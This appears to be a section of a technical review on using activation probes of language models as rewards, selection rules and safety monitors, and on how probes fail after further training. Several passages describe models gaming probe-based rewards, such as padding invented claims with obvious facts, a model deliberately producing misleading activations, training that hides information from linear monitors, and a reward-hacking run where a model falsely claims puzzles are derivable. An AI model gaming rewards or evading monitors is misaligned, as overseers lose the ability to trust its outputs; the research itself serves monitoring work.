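| Share of answers scoring 0.8, after training with β = 0.2 | 99.5% | 69% |

Before training, 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are right, as are 20% of those scoring 0.2, so the probe passes a calibration test that pools the questions. Training doesn't change the accuracies in the top two rows, but answers to the hard question now make up 41% of those scoring 0.8, up from 10%, so pooled accuracy at that score falls to 0.65. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.71, while accuracy rises only from 0.50 to 0.57.

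Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of calibration using an ECE measured over a mixed set of questions. To check calibration within a question, they have to sample many answers to it, as Kadavath and colleagues did to make labels for P(IK).

### What breaks the ideal case

Real training departs from this ideal in at least three ways. First, it can make an answer common even if the starting model would almost never have written it. With β = 0.05, the probability of an answer scoring 1 grows by a factor of exp(20), about 485 million, relative to that of an answer scoring 0. No realistic test set would contain an answer that was so rare before training. The derivation guarantees only that accuracy at a score of 0.99 stays what it was for the starting model. If that model hardly ever produced such scores, nobody knows what the accuracy was.

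Repeated training can weaken the penalty even if β stays the same. Some developers train in rounds and use the result of each round as the reference model for the next. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that, in the ideal case, several of these rounds are equivalent to one round with a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the starting probabilities by another factor of exp(*s*/β), so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

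The derivation also fails if the reader copy changes during training, because the score is then no longer a fixed function of the prompt and the answer. Two answers that scored the same at the start may score differently later, and an answer's score may rise from 0.3 to 0.8 without the answer becoming more likely to be right.

Even with fixed scores, learning can shift probability among answers that score the same. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) analyse GRPO, a widely used method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. More common answers turn up in more of the samples, so training reinforces them more often. For two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂, Lochab and colleagues find that the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio at each step is

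$$\eta\, A\, K\, (\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

where η is the learning rate, *K* the number of samples, and *A* a positive number that says how far a correct answer's reward lies above the average. The gap between the answers therefore tends to grow, and it grows faster as it widens. The mechanism needs equal rewards rather than correctness, so it should apply to equal probe scores too.

For example, suppose a model gives one wrong answer 30% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. A probe gives both a score of 0.4, and the model's other answers score lower. The probe is calibrated at 0.4, because 40% of the answers with that score are right. If training then shifts the model towards the more common, wrong answer, accuracy at that score falls towards zero.

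In a toy experiment without a KL penalty, Lochab and colleagues found that probability concentrated on the correct answer that was most common at the start. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a toy experiment with 100 possible actions, including two separate groups of equally rewarded actions. GRPO kept both groups whenever the training included a KL penalty. A penalty may therefore limit this drift, but a language model can't adjust each answer separately, as these small models nearly can. An update that makes one short answer more probable will often do the same for other short answers.

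### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which apply to self-knowledge probes.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores selects for large errors as well as for the goal. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the P(IK) estimates scatter between 0.3 and 0.7. If a developer lets the model answer only the questions with the highest estimates, it will still get about half of them wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls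 it the easiest kind to beat, with Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because a calibrated head would output 0.5 for every question here, which would keep the developer from expecting better than 50% but wouldn't help find questions the model is more likely to get right.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads to cases unlike those in which the measure worked. A correctness probe might learn from solutions of 50 to 300 words, where longer ones are usually better. If training then produces 3,000-word solutions, that relationship may no longer hold. Linear probes are especially prone to this because their weighted sum keeps growing as activations move further in the direction of the weights, even beyond the examples used to fit the probe. Bayes' rule gives less protection here because the old data provide little evidence about the new region.

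The causal kind arises when someone changes a measure without changing what normally makes it go up. For example, the model whose probe detected only length learned to write every answer briefly. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a direct form, metric manipulation, such as a teacher changing grades instead of teaching the students. The activation term can have a similar effect when it changes an answer's score without changing the answer.

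Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A policy rewarded by a probe is in much the same position as the breeders. For example, if the reward is the average score over all the claims in a response, the policy can learn to surround an invented claim with obvious facts. It can learn this without intending to deceive, because training reinforces any padding that scores well. A model that knew about the probe and deliberately produced misleading activations would be a clearer example of an adversary.

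The categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart, and a policy that learns to pad its answers may also produce responses very different from those used to fit the probe.

### Overoptimization of reward models

Before anyone used probes as rewards for language models, researchers had measured the same problem in reward models. The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the score given by the large one, called the "gold" score,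 which rose at first and later fell.

They described the rise and fall in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$\text{best of } n:\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\; d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

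Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting model, so its effect was much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. They also caution against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-*n* selection did for the same gain, and a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

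Noise alone can't easily explain the decline. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, true reward still rises, by half a point on average for each extra point of measured reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Their argument also applies to the fall in accuracy in Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs, since simple noise in the probe could explain a small gain but not a loss.

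A reward model is in effect a separate, frozen reader with a detached score, so these declines happened without an activation term or a changing reader. Freezing the reader copy and detaching the score prevent some probe failures, but they do not protect against answers that the probe misjudges.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves in methods that learn directly from preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. This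 may be a reason to reward a probe's probability, which can't be wrong by more than 1, rather than the weighted sum inside the sigmoid, which has no limit.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a given amount of preference data lets developers optimize. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

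where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* the allowed KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization brings no more improvement and may do harm. Ten times as much data raises that limit by only log 10, about 2.3. They tested the dependence on data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the peak gold scores well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model and did not train a new policy.

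Aouad and colleagues' proof also contains a version of the calibration result. If the measured reward of each response is the average true reward given the preference data, the two rewards have equal averages under any policy that uses no information about the true reward beyond that data. A language model trained on a probe's score may not meet that condition. Its weights hold much information about its answers that the probe's score doesn't capture, and training can change which of two equally scored answers it is more likely to give.

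## Acting on the score without retraining the model

A developer can act on a probe's score without changing the language model. A given answer then always gets the same score, and only the set of answers that reach the user changes. If the system judges each answer separately, the scores stay as well calibrated as they were, as long as the questions stay the same. But if it compares several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a probe that passed its calibration test can become badly overconfident.

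### Declining to answer

The simplest rule is to release an answer if its probe score is above a threshold and otherwise decline to answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. When the system kept the 70% of answers with the highest probe scores, accuracy on those answers rose by 4.2 percentage points. The probe was better at selecting accurate answers than surface features such as answer length and token probabilities. Such a rule also withholds some correct answers, and Obeso and colleagues considered their own threshold impractical for this reason.

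A threshold doesn't change the relation between score and accuracy. Whether the system releases an answer depends only on its score *s*, so for every value *v* above the threshold

$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid s = v,\ \text{released}) = \Pr(\text{right} \mid s = v)$$

Average accuracy rises only because the low-scoring answers are withheld. AUROC will often be lower among the released answers than among all answers, because many of the easily recognized wrong answers are gone.

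### Deciding whether to call a tool

Many language models can also run commands, search the web or send messages, and a mistake there can do more damage than a wrong sentence. Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, give the example of a user who asks for the file slash.txt to be removed and a model that responds with a command to delete everything. As with penalized answers, the right threshold depends on the stakes. If a correct call is worth 1, no call is worth 0 and a wrong call costs *c*, the system should make a call only if its probability *p* of being correct satisfies

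$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

When a wrong call costs 9 times what a correct one gains, the threshold is 0.9.

To estimate *p*, Subramani and colleagues turn the activations at each layer into a provisional output and measure how similar each one is to the model's final tool call. A small classifier combines these similarities with the probability the model gave to the call. They trained it on 1,500 labelled examples and tested it on 750 more, covering 50 tools. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The last three columns give the average value per request at different penalties for a wrong call.

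| Estimate of *p* | Calibration error | *c* = 1/9 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Model's own probability, recalibrated | 0.039 | 0.356 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| MICE, tools absent from its training data | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.011 | −0.016 |

With the model's own probability, the system made so many wrong calls with high penalties that making no calls would have been better. Recalibration removed that loss but produced no gain. MICE had almost the same calibration error but did better because it separated correct calls from wrong ones more accurately. Its gain was still only 0.024 per request, or about the benefit of one correct call every 42 requests. With unfamiliar tools, the gain became a small loss because the threshold was not adjusted for the changed relation between score and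 accuracy.

A probe's score can also determine when a model asks for help. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a student model asks a teacher model questions when a probe gives it a low chance of success. The probe's Brier score ranged from 0.157 for a student with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion.

### Stopping a reasoning model early

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and some of it may be unnecessary. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question using only the reasoning written so far. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion).

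On DeepSeek-R1, a linear probe on a single token's activations predicted the final choice 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% for a control probe trained on random labels. An attention probe reached 88%. It learns how much weight to give each token and pools the activations of all the tokens so far, so it can draw on the few places in a long text where the model's choice is readable.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, the probe could often predict the model's choice almost from the start, long before the text gave any sign of it. Boppana and colleagues call the remaining text "reasoning theater". On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy rose gradually as the model worked.

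They then stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence in one option crossed a threshold, and took that option as the answer. They report saving up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. A 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens, and an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%, each keeping 97% of the original accuracy. A model that normally gets 90% of questions right would then get about 87% right.

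This probe estimates what the model will answer, not whether that answer is right. It can't identify a mistake the model is sure to make, and stopping early can prevent the model from correcting one. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would have been right in Python 2. The model then noticed the difference between the versions and changed its answer. A threshold slightly below 90% would have stopped the model before it made that correction.

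Checking the score repeatedly can also make a probe overconfident at the moment of stopping, even if it is calibrated at each step. A noisy score gets many chances to cross the threshold, and the system stops the first time it does. Boppana and colleagues measured accuracy at the stopping point, so their figures include this effect, but a calibration curve drawn from randomly chosen steps would not show it.

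### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can also generate several drafts and show the user the highest-scoring one, as Yeung and Ramaswamy did with their Countdown probe. Selecting drafts this way can ruin calibration even though the model, the probe and the questions stay the same.

Suppose half of all prompts are easy and half are hard. The model's drafts are right 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% of the time on hard ones. A probe gives a score of "high" to 90% of the drafts for easy prompts and 10% of those for hard prompts, whether or not the draft is right. In other words, it recognizes easy prompts fairly well and knows nothing about individual drafts. With one draft per prompt, the accuracy of "high" drafts is

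$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.82$$

By the same calculation, 18% of the "low" drafts are right. If a developer reported these scores as 0.82 and 0.18, the probe would pass an ordinary calibration test perfectly. Its AUROC would also be 0.82.

Now the system writes 16 drafts for each prompt and picks a "high" one whenever there is one. Nearly every easy prompt has one. A hard prompt has none with probability 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 19%, so the other 81% of hard prompts now yield a "high" draft, which is still right only 10% of the time. The accuracy of the chosen "high" drafts falls to

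$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.81 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.81} \approx 0.54$$

| Drafts per prompt | Hard prompts with a "high" draft | Accuracy of chosen "high" drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 82% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% |
| 16 | 81% | 54% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

If the system shows a "low" draft when it has nothing better, overall accuracy is 50% with either 1 draft or 16, but the average score of the answers users see rises from 0.50 to 0.76. A developer who monitored only the score would mistake this rise for a large improvement in accuracy.

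Calibration broke down here because the probe was calibrated only on average over prompts, not within each prompt.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision theorists call this problem the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value tends to fall short of the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short by 0.85 on average. With 16 options, the expected shortfall is about 1.77.

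The shortfall is smaller when the options differ more. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated it for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The best option wins 73% of the time, and the expected shortfall is 0.54. When the values are three standard deviations apart, it is only 0.07. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, points out that the choice may be sensible and that the mistake is believing its estimate. Draft answers to a hard question are close to the worst case, because they are all about equally likely to be wrong and a high score is mostly luck.

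Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayes' rule before comparing them. In the example with 16 drafts, an easy prompt gets about 14 "high" scores and a hard one gets 1 or 2. If 2 of the 16 drafts score "high", the prompt is almost certainly hard, and the right estimate for either of those drafts is about 10%. A system could use the number of "high" scores to decide whether to answer, but it still couldn't tell which draft was correct.

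### Selection with real probes

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found much the same pattern in a real model. They fitted a linear probe to Qwen3-14B's activations at the last token before its answer. On TriviaQA, the probe's ECE was 0.015, against 0.178 for the model's verbally stated confidence. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probe score. The table compares this method with majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and with an oracle that succeeds whenever at least one sample is right.

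| Method | Accuracy with 16 samples | Accuracy with 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probe score | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Majority vote | 0.768 | 0.771 |
| Oracle | 0.860 | 0.879 |

Doubling the number of samples let the oracle find more right answers, but selecting by the probe's score did not. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.650, so its score was only weakly informative about individual answers. Ranking the answers by frequency worked at least as well.

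An ordinary AUROC can hide this weakness. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\, \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. If a test has only one answer per question, λ is zero, and the result doesn't measure how well the probe ranks drafts. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that reads only the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but within a problem it was 0.496. On 192,000 outputs from DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty reached 0.873 without using the reasoning. A system that used this probe to abandon unpromising attempts after four tokens would mostly abandon hard problems.

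Some probes help with selection, but simpler methods may help as much. In *Operational Proto-Introspection*, using a probe to choose among four drafts gave 34 right answers out of 39. Random choice would give about 23, and choosing by surface features alone gave 35.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction between questions and drafts to certainty, a measure of how strongly a model favours particular next tokens, rather than to a probe. In all five models they tested, certainty was better at identifying questions the model would get right than at identifying right answers to a given question. Information about difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate and late certainty to weight the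 responses' votes. This method was 79.5% accurate, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and used 17.6% as many tokens. The saving in tokens was much larger than the gain in accuracy, which depended on the model.

### When users and logs respond to the score

Answers with a given score stay equally accurate only if the population stays the same, and applying a threshold can change the population. In the example of easy and hard prompts, with one draft each and a rule that releases only "high" drafts, 82% of the released answers are right at first. Users then start resubmitting declined prompts, trying each one up to 16 times in total. If every attempt produces a fresh draft, 81% of hard prompts eventually get through, and the accuracy of released answers falls to 54%, the same as when the system chose from 16 drafts. Hard prompts now make up 88% of submissions, because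 easy ones usually get through the first time. A developer who automatically regenerates low-scoring answers causes the same problem, even if users never resubmit.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a predictor with parameters θ. A predictor is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so refitting it to that data would not change it.

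Refitting can lead to such a point. Suppose an event would happen 70% of the time if nobody predicted it, and each percentage point of the prediction above 50% makes the event 0.2 points more likely. Predicting 70% raises the frequency to 74%. Refitting gives a prediction of 74%, which raises the frequency to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the prediction is calibrated. This is a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example. By their formula, the lowest possible Brier score comes from predicting about 83%, although the event then happens only about 77% of the time. The overconfident prediction scores better because it makes the outcome less uncertain.

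Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data change only gradually with the predictor. A threshold can make the data change abruptly. Suppose a model gets 20% of a certain type of question right from memory and 90% right with a web search, and the system searches whenever the probe's score is below 0.5. The probe correctly gives these questions 0.2, so the system searches. If a developer refits the probe on the resulting logs, the score becomes 0.9 and the searches stop. Accuracy then falls to 20%, and the next refit brings the searches back. No score is stable, because any score below 0.5 leads to 90% accuracy and any other score leads to 20%. The developer can avoid this cycle by recording whether the model's answer before the search was right and fitting the probe to that.

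The reverse can happen if a system spends less computation on questions with low scores. More of those answers will be wrong, and the scores will seem accurate in the logs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines the general problem that a predictor can shape its own data and match the outcomes without necessarily being valuable. To find out whether the low scores were justified, the developer would have to give a random sample of those questions the full amount of computation.

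### Steering along the probe's direction

Steering, another way to use a probe without retraining, changes the model's activations while it writes. If hallucinated and correct answers differ along some direction in the activations, pushing the activations towards the correct side might prevent hallucinations.

Roy and colleagues tried this on the same seven models in which they had compared probes with output confidence. For each model, they computed a direction from the difference between average activations for hallucinated and correct answers. They added this direction, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations, to the activations at the probe's best layer just before the model wrote the first token of its answer. No wrong answers became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

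Steering changes the score. Adding α*v* to the activations changes a linear probe's weighted sum by α(*w* · *v*), whatever the model then writes. A developer could therefore improve the score at that point without correcting any answers.

Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or the intervention may have been too crude, since it changed one layer at one position. Their other tests give some support to the second explanation. The count stayed at zero even when the models chose tokens partly at random. Models that choose tokens this way will sometimes correct a wrong answer on a second try even without steering, so a count of exactly zero may mean that the steering damaged the models' ability to answer.

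Roy and colleagues also set a demanding measure by counting only correct answers as successes. Steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned, so for many of these trivia questions the most it could do was make the model admit that it doesn't know. They also note that Li and colleagues had earlier steered a model along truth-related directions to improve its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The result therefore shows that a direction useful for detecting hallucinations can be useless for correcting them, at least with this simple form of steering, but it doesn't rule out steering in general.

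*Operational Proto-Introspection* reports similar failures in a different kind of model. Steering along directions taken from probes did not improve the model's answers, and neither did extra computation on questions the probe marked as hard. A small adapter trained to respond to one such direction also failed. The paper compares the probe to a fuel gauge, which helps predict how a trip will end but can't add fuel if someone moves the needle.

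## Whether a probe still reads a model that has been trained further

The rules in the previous section acted on a probe's score while the language model stayed the same. But developers often keep training a model after fitting a probe to it, for example to teach it a new subject or improve the code it writes. A probe that reads the updated model's activations can then stop working, even though its score played no part in the training. A probe that reads a frozen copy of the starting model avoids this problem.

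Any experiment that trains a model on a probe's score needs a control run to measure this ordinary deterioration. Suppose such training lowers a frozen probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.70. If the same training without the probe's score would have lowered it to 0.80, making the probe a target caused only half of the drop. The control run has to move the model about as far from its starting point as the experimental run does, because a larger move will probably change the activations more, whatever the reward.

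The result also depends on the test texts. Running old texts through the updated model isolates the change in its activations. Testing the probe on texts that the updated model writes is closer to how developers would use the probe. But the updated model may make different mistakes, and AUROC can rise or fall just because these are easier or harder to detect.

### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, ordered by how much of the original probe the researcher replaces.

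| Level | Method | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the original probe unchanged | The old probe still detects the property |
| 2 | Fit a new linear probe at the same layer | The layer still carries the information in linear form |
| 3 | Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still carries the information in some form |
| 4 | Fit a probe at another layer | The information is present elsewhere in the model |
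| 5 | Have a different model read the input or output | The text gives the property away |

If a probe fails at level 1 and a new one succeeds at level 2, the model still contains the information, but the old probe no longer detects it. The two probes may rely on different correlates, so this doesn't prove that they detect the same thing.

Success at level 5 provides no information about the trained model's activations. This is a serious limitation for self-knowledge, because a separate model may produce the right answer on its own. The levels also describe only whether a probe can detect a property, not whether its scores are calibrated.

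### Three ways a representation can change

Fel and colleagues found three reasons why an old probe can fail by studying an image classifier. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In their training set of 2,066 birds, every land bird was over land and every water bird over water, so a model could classify all of them from the background alone. They trained a vision model called DINOv2 on these pictures and tried to stop it from relying on the background. To find the direction that represents the background, they showed the model each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in activations.

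Without any intervention, this direction barely changed during training. The model relied heavily on the background, and its accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was only 52%.

The first kind of change appeared when Fel and colleagues penalized the classifier for relying on the original direction. The classifier's accuracy on the worst combination rose, but it also began to represent the background in a new direction, where the penalty had no effect. A new linear probe can find this representation even when a probe for the old direction misses it.

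They explain the move with a simplified linear model in which a fixed operation *P* removes the old direction. The encoder's weights for the background, *W*<sub>b</sub>, then change at the rate

$$\dot{W}_b = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_b]$$

Here *x*<sub>b</sub> is the background, *w* the weights of the final layer, and δ the slope of the loss with respect to the model's prediction. The new representation grows along *Pw*, a direction the final layer already uses. It grows only while the model's errors are correlated with the background, so it stops growing once the background can't help reduce them. By the same logic, training should restore a representation of self-knowledge only if the task rewards the model for using it, for example by saying "I don't know" at the right times.

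Second, further training can erase the information a probe reads. Fel and colleagues recalculated the background direction every 100 steps so that the penalty followed it, and the result depended on the form of the penalty. With one form, the classifier stopped relying on the background but still represented it. With another, the activations for land and water backgrounds merged, and even a new nonlinear probe could not tell them apart.

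In the third case, the information remains only in a nonlinear form. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at an intermediate layer, which gives the activations for both backgrounds the same average. The original probe's AUROC at that layer was 0.44 and a new linear probe's was 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98.

An example with two activations, *a* and *b*, shows how this is possible. Suppose pictures with water backgrounds produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and pictures with land backgrounds produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But the quantity

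$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|a+b| - |a-b|\bigr)$$

is 1 for every water background and −1 for every land background. Later layers of a neural network can compute something close to this, which turns the information back into a linear form. In the LEACE experiment, linear probes worked again within two layers.

Whether a linear representation grows back or gives way to a nonlinear one can be determined by how often researchers update the direction they remove. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the current linear representation of a feature and removed it. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the linear representation grew back between removals. When they did it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4% of the variation in the feature, while a nonlinear probe could explain 99%. This is a single run of a toy model, but it suggests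 that training against a frequently refitted linear probe could make information unreadable to any linear probe.

All of these changes followed an intervention aimed at the feature itself. Ordinary training can also move or weaken a representation as a side effect, so one can't identify the cause from a new direction or a failed probe alone.

### Frozen probes after ordinary training

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured this side effect in two language models with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Duan fitted linear probes for four safety-related properties, none of which is self-knowledge: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes and either quantized the models (stored their weights less precisely to save memory) or fine-tuned them with adapters. The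 table covers 2,520 combinations of model, property, layer, update and random seed.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 | Share ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep a model's outputs the same, and it apparently leaves the activations mostly intact too. The damage also depended on the property being probed. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. Those refusal probes still worked fairly well even when the fine-tuning was meant to change how the model refuses, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

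In most of these cases the information had moved rather than disappeared. New linear probes that Duan fitted in 42 cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Recovery was less complete in a study of reinforcement learning on code. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) examined a model whose developers had published copies from different points in its training. Each prompt paired several names with tasks and then asked for one name's task, which the probe had to identify from the activations. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with a frozen probe and to 0.792 with new probes fitted to each copy, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. When the prompt contained ten pairs, the model itself also became worse at naming the right task, although the accuracy of a refitted probe did not clearly decline. The training did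 not reward the model for remembering such pairs.

At the other extreme, some frozen probes work almost as well after training that considerably changes the model's behaviour. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments included two training methods that used an external judge of the answers instead of a probe. On Mistral-7B, these cut the judge's average harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.25 and 0.27. The original probe's AUROC for distinguishing harmful answers from safe ones, measured on a fixed set of answers, was 0.87 before training and 0.86 and 0.87 after.

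Ordinary training can therefore lower a frozen probe's accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 15 percentage points. A fall of 0.05 in AUROC after training on a probe's score is weak evidence that the model has learned to exploit the probe, unless a matched run without the score shows a smaller fall.

### When the ranking survives but the cutoff fails

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, deliberately trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a flawed reward and then checked what an old probe could still detect. They gave the model logic puzzles, each with some facts, some rules and a goal, and it had to say whether the goal followed from the facts and rules. So that a program could check either answer, the model had to support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that did follow.

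The reward was flawed because answering "derivable" earned 0.6 points even without a valid proof. Answering "underivable" earned points only if the list passed the check, and the starting model's lists passed 77% of the time. In one run, a valid list earned 0.621 points, so an honest attempt at an underivable puzzle earned about 0.48 points on average (0.77 × 0.621), less than the 0.6 for claiming that the goal was derivable. The starting model labelled about 99% of underivable puzzles correctly. This fell to 1% after 40 training steps and to zero after 60.

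Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed, meaning the models now labelled at most 20% of underivable puzzles correctly. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but its old cutoff classified between 55% and 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable because their scores had risen. In models that ended the training honest, the old cutoff was still 91% to 99.6% accurate.

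The probe detects a property of the puzzle, so it isn't a self-knowledge probe in the usual sense. But a model that answers "derivable" every time is right exactly when the puzzle is derivable, so the probe also ranks that model's right answers above its wrong ones.

The shift must also have made the probe badly calibrated in the worst cases, though Bottman and Oblomkov measured cutoffs rather than calibration error. If half of the puzzles are derivable, calibrated probabilities must average 0.5, which they can't do when the probe gives nearly every puzzle a probability above 0.5.

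The way the model learned may explain why the ranking survived. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how training on one puzzle changes the model's answer to another. At the start of training, a derivable puzzle changed the answers to underivable puzzles about as much as another underivable puzzle did. It was as if the model were adjusting one general tendency to say "derivable". A uniform increase in that tendency would raise all the scores without changing their order.

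This explanation also raises the possibility that the probe learned to detect only the model's inclination towards one answer. The starting model was almost always right on underivable puzzles, so in the data used to fit the probe, the truth nearly always matched the answer the model was about to give. After a uniform shift, the inclination would still be weaker for underivable puzzles, so AUROC would stay high. Researchers could test whether the activations hold anything more by comparing the probe with the probabilities the model gives to the two answers.

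A similar shift can happen when training targets the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a frozen harmfulness probe whose average score fell for both harmful and benign answers. Its old cutoff eventually stopped flagging the harmful answers, although the two groups were still separable. This result and the logic-puzzle study together show that researchers can't tell from a shifted score alone whether training targeted the probe.

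### Lost "I don't know" answers and rotated directions

Bottman and Oblomkov also discuss a result by Shi and colleagues that is closer to self-knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning made models worse at saying "I don't know", but probes could still separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, including probes that Shi and colleagues had fitted to the original model and applied unchanged. *SEAT* (2025) also reports that after conventional fine-tuning, models often answered confidently where the original model would have declined. It proposes that fine-tuning displaces the activations that support declining. This explanation is compatible with Shi and colleagues' result, because displaced activations can still differ between answerable and unanswerable questions.

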